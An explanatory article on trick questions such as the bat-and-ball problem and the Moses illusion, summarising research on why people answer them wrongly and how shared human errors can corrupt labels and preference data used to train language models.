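# Trick questions that most people answer wrongly: cognitive reflection items, semantic illusions, language models and human labels

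## What makes a question a trick question of this kind?

A trick question has an obvious answer that is wrong. People also use the term for riddles, loaded questions and exam items with a catch in the wording. Psychologists who study reasoning use it more narrowly, for short questions that people are easily able to answer correctly but to which a large share of them give the same wrong answer. Most of the research is on two families of these questions, Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) items and semantic illusions. CRT items are small problems in arithmetic or logic. Semantic illusions are questions containing a false detail that people overlook even though they know the fact that contradicts it.

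Both began as tools for studying how people think, and researchers have since put them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train and test these programs partly on answers people supply, so when most people get a question wrong, the answer key is likely to be wrong too.

### The three original items

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-item CRT as a simple measure of one type of cognitive ability. Frederick told respondents only that the problems varied in difficulty and that they should try to answer as many as they could.

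"A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total," the first item begins. "The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball." The respondent has to give the price of the ball in cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, and it fails a simple check: a bat that costs a dollar more than a 10-cent ball costs $1.10, so the two together cost $1.20. To find the right price, let x be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two prices add up to the total:

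x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

So 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Frederick observes that nearly everyone who avoids "10 cents" gives the correct answer, so the main difficulty is noticing the mistake.

The second item is "If it takes 5 machines 5 minutes to make 5 widgets ..." The correct answer is 5 minutes, a number that already appears in the question. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines working side by side make 100 widgets in the same time. The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes.

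The third item is about a patch of lily pads in a lake that doubles in size every day. "If it takes 48 days for the patch to cover the entire lake," how long does it take to cover half of it? The usual wrong answer is 24 days, which is half of 48. The correct answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles in the last day to fill the lake. On day 24 it still has 24 doublings left and covers one part in 2²⁴ of the lake, or roughly one seventeen-millionth.

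The trick does not depend on the objects in the question. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) treats the three items as three types and describes what makes the wrong answer tempting in each. When people read "more than", they are tempted to subtract one number from the other. When they see the row of fives, they are tempted to complete a second row in the same pattern. In the lily-pad type, they treat exponential growth as if it were linear. Anyone who knows a type can write new items, and *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) includes several. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker seems to cost $160 but actually costs $80.

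### The Moses question

The standard example of a semantic illusion requires no arithmetic: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although most of them know that in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that the psychologists Erickson and Mattson demonstrated the effect in 1981. Hagendorff and Fabi include a question that works the same way, about where on their bodies whales have their gills. Whales are mammals and have no gills.

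The correct response to such a question is to reject its premise, but researchers differ over how a respondent should express that. Speckmann and Unkelbach accept "can't say". The abstract of *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* treats "zero" as the right answer, presumably because Moses took no animals on any ark. The disagreement matters little, since "two" is wrong either way, but whoever writes the answer key has to decide which response counts as correct and tell respondents in advance that some questions have no ordinary answer.

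### Three conditions

Bat-and-ball problems and Moses questions look quite unlike each other. They belong together because they meet the same three conditions:

1. There is one defensible correct answer.
2. There is one wrong answer that comes to mind first.
3. The respondent has the knowledge to do better.

Experimenters follow rules close to this list when they write new Moses questions. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, required that a question test common knowledge, that the false term resemble the term it replaced in meaning and grammar, and that the altered question have no literal answer. The first rule means that respondents can answer correctly. The second keeps the usual answer tempting, since the illusion vanishes when Nixon replaces Moses. The third makes rejecting the question the only correct response.

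Many difficult questions lack a tempting wrong answer. Frederick's example is the square root of 19,163. It can be worked out with a method and some patience (it is about 138.43), but no number comes to mind first, and people who get it wrong have no particular reason to make the same mistake. His problem about a banana and a bagel is closer to the bat and the ball. The two cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet respondents miss the bat-and-ball version far more often. The round numbers make the difference, because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents, while 37 cents has no obvious split.

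Riddles are harder to classify, because a good riddle also has a clear answer that everyone could have found. *Solving stumpers, CRT and CRAT* (Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick, 2019) gives this example: Andy is Bobbie's brother, but Bobbie is not Andy's brother. The solution is that Bobbie is a girl. An earlier paper, *Learning psychology from riddles* (Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick, 2018), calls such riddles "stumpers" and distinguishes them from the bat-and-ball problem because they typically leave people with no satisfying answer. When people do reply, they improvise. In one stumper, a man in black walks down a black road with no streetlights on, and a driver without headlights still sees him in time. The solution is that it is daytime, but respondents who missed this proposed the moon, the whites of the man's eyes and, in one case, a firefly.

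Some riddles depend on a pun, such as "What gets wetter as it dries?" The answer is a towel, because a towel dries other things. Bar-Hillel and colleagues class riddles that exploit a word with several meanings as linguistic stumpers. A listener who fails has settled on the wrong sense of "dries", but has not made a reasoning error or overlooked a false statement. The riddle also has no standard wrong answer.

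A wrong answer can also come from plain ignorance. A person who believes that Moses built the Ark will also answer "two", and for that person the question contains no trick. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, defines a semantic illusion as occurring only when the person demonstrably has the correct knowledge. Kamas and colleagues followed one of their experiments with direct questions, such as who brought the animals into the Ark. Their students answered about 76 percent of these correctly, and the researchers kept a student's response to a question only if the student had answered its follow-up correctly. Speckmann and Unkelbach asked 120 people from their usual student population direct questions about the 40 facts behind their items, and 69.7 percent of the answers were correct. Researchers who skip this check therefore risk counting a fair number of errors caused by ignorance as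 illusions.

The standard CRT has no such follow-up, so the evidence that respondents could have done better is more indirect. The sums are small, people understand the solutions once somebody explains them, and they do much better on the banana and bagel problem. Still, some respondents may miss an item only because they are weak at arithmetic.

### Correct, intuitive, atypical

Rather than only counting right answers, researchers often sort answers to trick questions into three categories: correct, intuitive and atypical. The intuitive answer is the wrong answer that the question is designed to suggest, such as 10 cents, 100 minutes, 24 days or "two". An atypical answer is any other answer, including evasions and nonsense.

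Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?*, counted all three among some 370 students at the University of Waterloo who had not seen the items before:

| Item | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 5 cents: 113 | 10 cents: 242 | any other, such as $1.05: 18 |
| Machines and widgets | 5 minutes: 113 | 100 minutes: 218 | any other, such as 20 minutes: 42 |
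| Lily pads | 47 days: 161 | 24 days: 152 | any other: 60 |

The bat and ball item and the machines item were equally hard, with 113 students solving each and 260 missing each, but they differed in how often the wrong answers matched. As the third column shows, 93 percent of the wrong answers about the ball were the same, compared with 84 percent for the machines and 72 percent for the lily pads. Frederick had noticed the same pattern in his own data, where the answers 10, 100 and 24 dominated the errors. Two groups can have identical scores even if everyone in one makes the same error and everyone in the other makes a different one, so distinguishing them requires a record of which wrong answer each person gave.

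For semantic illusions, a wrong answer should also count as intuitive only if the answerer knows the fact that the question gets wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues asked language models about the architect of the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, in a question that placed the church somewhere else. When a model replied "Antoni Gaudí", they reset it and asked where the church stands. If it failed that question, they reclassified its first answer from intuitive to atypical, since a model that lacked the fact could not have overlooked it. Speckmann and Unkelbach made a similar distinction by offering people four options: the intuitive answer, one other wrong answer ("three", for the Moses question), "can't say", which was correct, and "don't know", for people who lacked the fact. In their first experiment, participants chose the intuitive answer almost sixteen times as often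 as the other wrong one. Some of that gap may be an artifact, because the options were always in the same order and participants could have learned to favor the first.

The word "intuitive" describes the answer more than the person who gives it. Pennycook and colleagues gave students a questionnaire on how far they trusted their gut feelings. The share of a student's wrong answers that were intuitive was almost unrelated to that trust (a correlation of 0.05). Hagendorff and colleagues speak of a language model's "intuition" for convenience and do not mean to equate its workings with human thought.

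### Language models and the people who label for them

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers train the model by running it on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and adjusting the numbers that govern its computation so that it predicts the next token better. Because the model takes in its own output along with the question, it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

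Developers also need data on which answers are good. They get it from labelers, people whom they pay or ask to supply the answer, category or preference that a model is trained or tested on. One labeler may sort messages into spam and not spam, while another may write example answers to questions. Because individuals make mistakes, developers often give the same item to several labelers and treat the answer that most of them chose, called the majority label, as correct. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, a comparison of people with two OpenAI models, cites work by Osborne and colleagues that lists human annotations as one of the ways human biases can enter a model.

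People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Preference data are records of which of two model answers a person judged better. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If a labeler believes the ball costs 10 cents and prefers the answer with that figure, training on that choice raises the wrong answer's score.

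A mistaken labeler does limited damage as long as the others err independently. Suppose three labelers out of ten know the price of the ball. If the other seven write down seven different wrong prices, 5 cents still leads with three votes, and the developer can see from the spread of answers that something is wrong with the item. If all seven write 10 cents, that becomes the majority label, and the developer is unlikely to notice a problem, because the votes look like those for a fairly easy question on which a few people slipped.

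## Why do most people get the bat-and-ball question wrong?

Most people do get it wrong, though the size of the majority depends on who takes the test. Frederick gave the three CRT items to 3,428 people in 35 studies, beginning in January 2003. Most of them were undergraduates in the American Midwest and Northeast who received $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire. On average they solved 1.24 of the three items, so about 41 percent of their answers were correct. The samples were far apart:

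| Sample | People | Mean score (of 3) | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Picnickers at a Boston fireworks display | 195 | 1.53 | 24% | 26% |
| Harvard (a student choir) | 51 | 1.43 | 20% | 20% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
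| All studies | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

These scores are for the whole test, but they still limit how many people could have got the bat-and-ball question wrong. At Toledo, 64 percent of the students got no questions right, so at least 64 percent got this one wrong. At MIT, 48 percent got every question right, so at most 52 percent got this one wrong, and probably only a minority answered 10 cents.

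Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, pooled 118 studies with 44,558 participants from 21 countries (the journal version appeared in 2019). The bat-and-ball item was solved by 32 percent of people and the lily-pad item by 48 percent. The pooled data recorded only whether each answer was right, so the share of intuitive answers must be estimated. If the same share of errors was intuitive as among Pennycook and colleagues' Waterloo students, about 63 percent of people answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball item, a majority, and about 37 percent answered 24 days to the lily-pad item, fewer than answered it correctly.

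Direct counts show the same pattern. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) tested 391 undergraduates at Lancaster and Derby, none of whom knew the questions. On the ball question, 259 (66 percent) said 10 cents, and on the machines question, 209 (53 percent) said 100 minutes. On the lily-pad question, 179 (46 percent) said 24 days, more than the 163 who answered correctly, whereas at Waterloo the correct answer was slightly more common. It is therefore safe to say that most people give the intuitive answer about the ball, a little less safe to say so about the machines, and wrong to say so about the lily pads.

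In regressions by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, being a student added about 14 percentage points to the chance of solving the bat-and-ball item, though fewer than half of students solved it. Women were about 11 points less likely than men to solve it. Frederick found that women who missed an item nearly always gave the intuitive answer, while men's errors were more varied (on the item about machines making widgets, some men wrote 20, 500 or 1). He took this as a sign that men reflect more on their answers. But the women in his studies did just as well as the men on a general ability test, and they said they deliberated longer before reaching a conclusion.

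### An easier question

Kahneman and Frederick proposed in 2002 that people often respond to a hard question by answering an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. The bat-and-ball question becomes easier if readers shorten "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" to "the bat costs $1.00". The ball then costs the rest of the $1.10, so ten cents is the correct answer to the easier question.

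Frederick had some informal evidence that people think of 10 cents first. Those who solved the problem often crossed out 10 cents in the margin and wrote 5 next to it, and he never saw the reverse.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé tested the idea in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). They wrote a control version of the problem without the words "more than", so that there was nothing to substitute. In one such item, a magazine and a banana together cost $2.90, and the magazine costs $2. Here the quick subtraction gives the right answer, 90 cents, and accuracy was very high. So people can do the subtraction and understand what they have to find, but they have trouble when the problem includes the comparison.

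This result could also arise simply because the control version is easier. The confidence ratings are more informative. People who swap the questions without noticing have in effect solved the control version, so they should feel equally sure of both answers. But participants were less sure of their wrong answer about the ball. Substitution may well explain why people answer 10 cents, but those who make it seem to sense that something is wrong. *The bat-and-ball problem* (2019) also challenges the assumption that the error is unconscious.

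The banana-and-bagel problem allows the same misreading (subtracting 13 cents from 37 gives 24 cents for the bagel), yet far fewer people make that mistake. The wording alone therefore can't fully explain the substitution.

### Do people notice the conflict?

The lower confidence is an example of what psychologists call conflict detection, which occurs when a person registers that the first answer to come to mind clashes with something else she knows, whether or not she can explain the clash. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman had developed the method in *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), using two other well-known reasoning problems.

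In their first experiment, 247 undergraduates at the University of Leuven solved six problems about people drawn at random from a group. In one problem, the group consisted of 995 women and 5 men. The person drawn was Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree and likes to go out with friends, play loud music and drink beer. The students had to say whether Jo was more likely to be a man or a woman. The description suggests a man, but Jo is more likely to be a woman because the group has so many more women. The description and the group sizes conflicted in this way in three of the problems. In the other three, the researchers switched the group sizes so that both suggested the same answer. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

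The students solved 20 percent of the problems with a clash and 95 percent of those without one. Their confidence was about 10 points lower after a clash, and the gap was the same size when De Neys and colleagues counted only the wrong answers. To check whether the students had caught on to the pattern after a few problems, the researchers compared only the first problem each student saw, and the gap was still there.

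A second experiment, with 147 other students, used problems like this one: Bill is punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. Is it more likely that he plays in a rock band, or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band? The second option cannot be more likely, because anyone who fits it also fits the first. Only 24 percent got this right, compared with 96 percent on a version where the tempting option was also correct. Confidence again fell by about 10 points, although the comparison of first problems just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. In a third experiment, the drop was 10 points among 16-year-olds and only 4 among 13-year-olds, which fits other evidence that the ability to monitor one's thinking matures late.

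It is harder to say what the students noticed. In an earlier study, De Neys and Glumicic had asked people to think aloud over problems like the one about Jo, and those who erred hardly ever mentioned the group sizes. De Neys and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is implicit. They also consider the possibility that people weigh the group sizes against the description and find the description more persuasive. Reduced confidence would then reflect a close call, and people would not be acting against their better judgment. This is quite plausible for Jo, since a description carries some information about a person's sex. It is much less plausible for the ball, where there is nothing to weigh because the prices either add up or they do not, so the 2013 experiment is the better evidence on this point. Even there, people may have felt surer of the control item just because its wording and sum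 are simpler.

### Do people fail to check?

Frederick built the CRT on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is quick and effortless, as when someone recognizes a math teacher's face, while System 2 takes effort and follows learned rules. Theories that rest on this distinction are called dual-process theories. In the simplest of them, System 1 supplies the answer of 10 cents, and people who get the question wrong never use System 2 to check it. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, call such people cognitive misers, who give the first response that comes to mind.

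If they are right, wrong answers should be quick and correct ones slow. Stupple and colleagues timed their 391 students to find out. The items appeared on a computer screen one at a time, in random order, and the clock ran until the student submitted an answer. Students who took longer did score higher, but the correlation between total time and score was only 0.18, which means that time accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores. The median times in seconds were:

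| Item | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35.0 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| Machines and widgets | 28.8 | 24.3 | 34.3 |
| Lily pads | 28.2 | 25.0 | 50.6 |

Intuitive answers were reliably faster than correct ones only on the bat-and-ball problem. On the other two items, the difference was small enough to be chance. The slowest answers to those items were the atypical ones, from students whom Stupple and colleagues call "cognitive wastrels" because they apparently put a lot of effort into a method that could not work. Students who were faster on the lily pad item even tended to have higher scores overall. This makes sense if solving it depends on seeing that a half-covered lake is one doubling away from a fully covered one, since anyone who starts calculating has probably missed this.

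Even for the bat-and-ball question, 19 seconds is a long time for a reflexive answer. The question has 23 words, which take perhaps six or seven seconds to read, and typing a number takes another second or two. That leaves people who answer "10 cents" about ten seconds to think. Stupple and colleagues suggest that some of them doubt the answer but find no better one. Others may begin a calculation and give up, or use the time to justify their first answer. None of these people are acting as cognitive misers, though they all still answer "10 cents".

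Attempts to make people try harder give more direct evidence than response times, which cannot show how the same people would have answered if they had thought for longer. Stupple and colleagues describe experiments in which Thompson and co-workers made the items harder to read. This slowed people down, but in two of the experiments only those with high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, got more answers right, and other researchers are cautious even about that result. In the pooled data of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, about 15 percent of people were in studies that paid for correct answers, and they performed no better than the rest. The data do not include the amounts, which may have been trivial. Still, payment would probably make some difference if most people could solve the problem but could not be bothered to.

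So failing to check is probably part of why people get the bat-and-ball question wrong, but a poor explanation for errors on the other two items. The three items are also not very consistent with one another. Stupple and colleagues measured this consistency with Cronbach's alpha and got 0.47, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low CRT score may therefore have more than one cause.

### Reflection or arithmetic?

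Some people may check their answer, see that it fails and be unable to find the right one. Others may not know how to check. The CRT consists of mathematics problems, so mathematical skill presumably plays some role, and Frederick's correlations suggest that the role is large. CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematical part of the SAT, but at only 0.24 with the verbal part and 0.22 with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. (The questionnaire relied on self-report, which may have weakened the last correlation.) In two earlier experiments by Stupple and other co-workers, working memory capacity strongly predicted CRT performance. Working memory is the ability to hold and handle several pieces of information at once, which is roughly what a person needs to try out prices for the ball.

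The pattern of errors seems to count against this explanation. People who are bad at arithmetic should give many different wrong answers, but only 15 of the 391 students gave an atypical answer to the ball question. Weak arithmetic or a faulty method could account for more of the errors on the machines question, where 63 students gave an atypical answer.

But the argument from the pattern of errors is weaker than it looks. A student who cannot set up the equation still has to write something, and 10 cents may be the only answer she has. Stupple and colleagues call this possibility a "computational escape hatch". Her answer is the same as that of a student who never doubted it, so researchers have to measure numerical skill independently to tell the two apart. Sinayev and Peters did so and concluded that numerical ability explains much of the link between CRT scores and good decisions, but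 that detecting and correcting a wrong intuition also matters. Campitelli and Gerrans similarly found roles for both numerical ability and a willingness to consider alternatives.

Several different failures probably lead people to answer "10 cents." That would also explain why remedies aimed at only one of them, such as giving people more time or offering them more money, do so little.

### Some people are right from the start

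All of these accounts assume that everybody thinks of 10 cents and that the successful minority then overcomes it. Bago and De Neys (2019) questioned this in *The Smart System 1*. Their two-response method is a way of catching the first answer before deliberation can change it:

1. The participant sees a pattern of dots and has to remember it, which occupies working memory.
2. The problem appears, and the participant must answer within a few seconds.
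3. The participant reproduces the pattern.
4. The same problem appears again. This time there is no deadline and nothing to remember, and the participant gives a final answer.

A person who answers 10 cents under time pressure and 5 cents after deliberating has corrected an intuition, as the standard theory requires. But Bago and De Neys found that many of the people whose final answer was correct had already given it under time pressure, so thinking longer confirmed their first answer.

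This concerns people who answer correctly, so it does not explain why most people are wrong, but it does change our understanding of how the two groups differ. If good reasoners often have better first ideas, perhaps because they have practiced arithmetic until it became automatic, then telling everyone else to reflect more will not make them good reasoners. Frederick's crossed-out tens are still evidence that other people reach the right answer by correcting themselves.

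We can't be sure that the first answers were intuitive. A deadline and a row of dots make deliberation difficult but not impossible, and anyone used to algebra can solve the problem quickly. Meyer and Frederick (2023) are also doubtful, and devote an appendix to what they call the "putative evidence for intuitive solutions".

Some people also get the right answer immediately because they remember it. The CRT became so popular that between 44 and 51 percent of participants in Haigh (2016) and Stieger and Reips (2016) had seen at least some of it before. Those who had seen the items scored higher, but this doesn't by itself show that exposure raises scores or that the error rates in newer studies are too low.

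The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because people who remember having seen the puzzle may have been better at it to begin with, or more interested in such things. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) avoided this problem by following the same people from one test to the next, and found that repeated exposure made little difference. This isn't so surprising, because a person who is satisfied with 10 cents and is never told it's wrong learns nothing from answering again.

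Brañas-Garza and colleagues checked whether scores had risen over the years as the items became more familiar. The share of people who solved all three items rose by about one percentage point a year, but the trend was much weaker without studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants can look up the answers. The bat-and-ball item on its own showed no significant trend. Bialek and Pennycook (2017) report that CRT scores predict other measures just as well among people who have taken the test before. Familiarity has probably inflated some scores, mostly online ones, but most people still get the bat-and-ball item wrong. The Waterloo and the Lancaster and Derby samples avoid the problem because they include only people who had not seen the items.

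### Errors that survive the answer

Many people keep their wrong answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it, which suggests that failing to check is not the whole explanation. This finding comes from *The formation and revision of intuitions*, by Meyer and Frederick, which is by far the largest test of whether pointing people toward the error corrects it, with 59 studies and 72,310 participants. According to its abstract, which the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023) quotes at length, the researchers were looking for ways to stimulate reflection and unexpectedly found that the wrong intuition often survived whatever reflection they could induce.

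*A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, a forum post about the study, reproduces a version of the question that included the answer. In this version, the bat and the ball cost $110 together, and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. The question was followed by a statement that the answer is $5 and a request to enter the number 5 in the blank. Of the people who saw this version, 23 percent did not give the correct answer.

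The 23 percent who did not write 5 may not all have considered $5 and rejected it. Every large survey includes people who click through without reading, and others may have suspected a trick and refused to copy an answer on command. But weak arithmetic cannot be the reason, because there was no arithmetic left to do. More encouragingly, 77 percent did write 5, far more than solve the ordinary version, so most people who would have missed the problem will accept the answer when given it.

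Meyer draws the lesson, in an article by CUHK Business School, where he works, that "initial conclusions can be very sticky", even if people reached them with very little thought. This is a problem for the simple dual-process account, in which System 2 is reliable and people err only when they don't use it. Meyer and Frederick write that System 1 processes often appear to override or corrupt those of System 2. Someone who already has 10 cents in mind may add up the prices looking for a way to make them fit that answer. The long response times that Stupple and colleagues recorded for wrong answers are compatible with this.

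### Is it a fair question?

Other critics accept all these findings but deny that they show a defect. Psychologists who study ecological rationality, especially Gerd Gigerenzer, judge a mental habit by how well it works in the situations where people normally use it. Splitting a total into its obvious parts is quick and usually correct. A shopper who sees a total of $1.10 on a receipt for two items and knows that one cost a dollar is right to conclude that the other cost ten cents. Frederick selected his items because they produce impulsive errors. On this view, they resemble visual illusions in that they make a normally reliable habit fail, so a person who gets them wrong may still have excellent habits.

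A related objection is that people give a good answer to a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. De Neys and colleagues report this objection to their own materials. Students may think the problem about Jo asks what sort of person Jo is, which would make "a man" a good answer. They reply that such students should have felt no doubt, but confidence fell when the group sizes pointed the other way, so the students must have considered the group sizes relevant.

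The second objection is weaker for the bat-and-ball question. Stupple and colleagues note that nobody disputes the arithmetical standard for the CRT, which is unusual among the problems psychologists use to study reasoning. People also tend to accept the solution once they see it. Frederick quotes the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who remarked that charitable readings of an error sometimes fail because people readily admit the error, or because the reading that would justify their answer is more embarrassing than the error.

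The point about useful habits is harder to dismiss, but there is some evidence against it. If the CRT only caught people in an artificial trap, its scores should be unrelated to choices that contain no trap. Frederick asked people whether they would rather have $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. Waiting earns the equivalent of about 280 percent annual interest. Of those who had solved all three CRT items, 60 percent chose to wait, compared with 35 percent of those who had solved none. When the choice was between $1,000 for certain and a 75 percent chance of $4,000, which pays three times as much on average, 57 percent of the high scorers took the gamble, compared with 37 percent of the low scorers. These choices were hypothetical, and the groups differed in general ability as well as in reflection, so the results don't show that a habit of answering "10 cents" costs anybody money. Preferring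 a certain $1,000 can also be reasonable, especially for someone who needs it.

The critics' best evidence is Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem. Two thirds of people get the price of the ball wrong, but far fewer get the price of the bagel wrong. The bat-and-ball result therefore doesn't show that two thirds of people get sums of this kind wrong when shopping.

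## Why do people miss the false detail in a semantic illusion?

Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents may be unable to set up the equation, but the Moses question requires no calculation, only a fact that most people know. Hagendorff and colleagues added semantic illusions to their tests of language models because a model that fails a CRT item might only be bad at mathematics. The puzzle with people is why they answer "two" despite knowing the fact.

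### The first experiments

In their 1981 study, Erickson and Mattson showed people trivia questions on a computer screen, one at a time for five seconds each. Four of the questions contained a false detail. One was the Moses question, and another was about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although the fish swallowed Jonah.

Erickson and Mattson told their participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modeled their instructions on Erickson and Mattson's and included the example of why President Gerald Ford was forced to resign. Ford never resigned, so the right response is "can't say".

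Speckmann and Unkelbach report that, despite the warning, people who had the relevant knowledge missed the false detail in 52.3 percent of their answers to the four questions. That averages about two of the four questions per person, so it doesn't mean that 52 percent of people missed the false name in the Moses question. The share varies a lot between questions. In Song and Schwarz's experiments, 15 of 17 students who read the Moses question in an ordinary font answered "two". Only 14 of 30 answered "whale" or "fish" to the Joshua question, partly because another nine said they didn't know.

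Erickson and Mattson checked their participants' knowledge in all three of their experiments, according to Büttner's table of studies published up to 2001. If such a check comes after the trick question, it probably underestimates what people knew, because the trick question can interfere with it. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment from their laboratory in which students first read a question with the false name, the right name or no name. Later they answered a direct question, such as who took the animals on the Ark. Students who had read the false name gave it as their answer 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent after the right name and 3.3 percent after no name. Some people who fail the check therefore knew the right name before they read the trick question, and researchers who discard their answers exclude real cases of the illusion.

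### Near enough in meaning

In their third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the false name and found that Nixon does not produce the illusion. Summaries of the study differ on the other names. Speckmann and Unkelbach give an error rate of 52.3 percent again, while Büttner lists rates between 13.5 and 35.8 percent. In later experiments, the illusion also depended on how close the names were in meaning. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, also listed by Büttner, people accepted 29 percent of the false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, as Moses is to Noah, and 16 percent when it was less closely related, as Adam is.

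The main explanation is partial matching. Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it with Kamas and other co-workers. To answer a question, a reader has to find the right memory using only the words of the question. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all lead to the story of Noah, which contains the answer. The reader then accepts the question if it fits the story well enough, without checking every word. Moses fits fairly well because, as Kamas and colleagues point out, he and Noah are both old, bearded biblical characters associated with stories about water.

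They describe this as activation spreading through a network of connected ideas, with the terms in the question sharing a limited amount of activation. An example with invented numbers shows how a reader can miss Moses but notice Nixon. Suppose that "animals", "each kind", "Ark" and the name each get a quarter of the activation, and that the reader accepts the question if at least 80 percent of it reaches the Ark story. Nixon has no connection to the story, so only 75 percent reaches it and the reader rejects the question. If half of Moses's features fit the story, half of his quarter also reaches it. The total is then 75 + 12.5 = 87.5 percent, and the reader answers "two".

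If this is right, people should notice Moses more easily when they have just been thinking about how he differs from Noah. Kamas and colleagues tested this by asking another question before the critical one. Some students first had to say which sea Moses parted, something that sets him apart from Noah. Others had to say which religions study his story, something he has in common with Noah. Students overlooked the false term 30 percent of the time after a question about a difference, 41 percent after one about a similarity and 42 percent after an unrelated one.

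The false detail doesn't have to be a name. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Büttner's table shows that between 26 and 46 percent of people noticed the problem when the question was about a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with 73 to 93 percent when it was about a bicycle crash. Survivors don't need burial after either crash, but burial is a much more natural topic after a plane crash. Only 23 percent noticed when the researchers wrote "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself but includes the word "dead", which fits a question about burial.

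Two simpler explanations are that people never take in the false name, or that they fail to retrieve the fact that would expose it. Reder and Kusbit tested both in 1991. In one experiment, participants read the question one word at a time at their own pace, so the researchers could measure how long they spent on each word. If people missed the false name because they skipped over "Moses", they should have spent less time on it than people who caught it. If anything, they spent longer.

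To test the second explanation, Reder and Kusbit had people study the relevant facts beforehand. Studying made them faster and more accurate, mainly on the ordinary questions, but hardly better at catching false names. Across two experiments, people missed 31 percent of the false names after studying and 35 percent without studying, which Büttner does not count as a real difference. Kamas and colleagues found much the same. Their students still missed 29 percent of the false names shortly after reading sentences such as the one saying that Noah took two animals of each kind into the Ark.

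A memory that required exact matches would serve people worse than one that sometimes lets them overlook Moses. Few questions use the same words in which a person learned the fact, and nobody's face looks exactly the same twice. Kamas and colleagues mention S., a performer with an extraordinary memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. had trouble recognizing people because their expressions kept changing.

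### What makes people notice

Researchers have tried many ways to draw attention to the false detail. The figures below for Brédart and Modolo, Brédart and Docquier, and van Jaarsveld and colleagues come from Büttner's table.

| Change | Study | Missed in the comparison group or condition | Missed with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name in an opening phrase such as "It was Moses who" | Brédart and Modolo | 34% | 9% |
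| False word underlined, in capitals | Brédart and Docquier | 32% | 14% |
| False word in capitals | Kamas and colleagues | 34% | 25% |
| Instructions that stress accuracy | Van Jaarsveld and co-workers | 33% | 18% |
| Moses question in a font that is hard to read | Song and Schwarz | 88% | 53% |
| Up to €12 for correct answers | Speckmann and Unkelbach | 45% | 39% |

Putting the false word in focus has the largest effect relative to where people started, but part of the gain may come from people becoming more suspicious of every question. Someone who answers "can't say" every time will catch every false name without having become any better at recognizing one, so researchers also have to count how often people reject sound questions. Kamas and colleagues did this in two experiments that used capital letters for focus. Wrong rejections rose from 4 to 9 percent in one and from 4 to 6 percent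 in the other. The students also became slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart, going from 0.79 to 0.83 and from 0.83 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The capitals therefore improved detection a little, but they also made students more suspicious of any question that contained them. Brédart and Modolo had no true versions of their critical sentences, so their much larger effect could be suspicion too.

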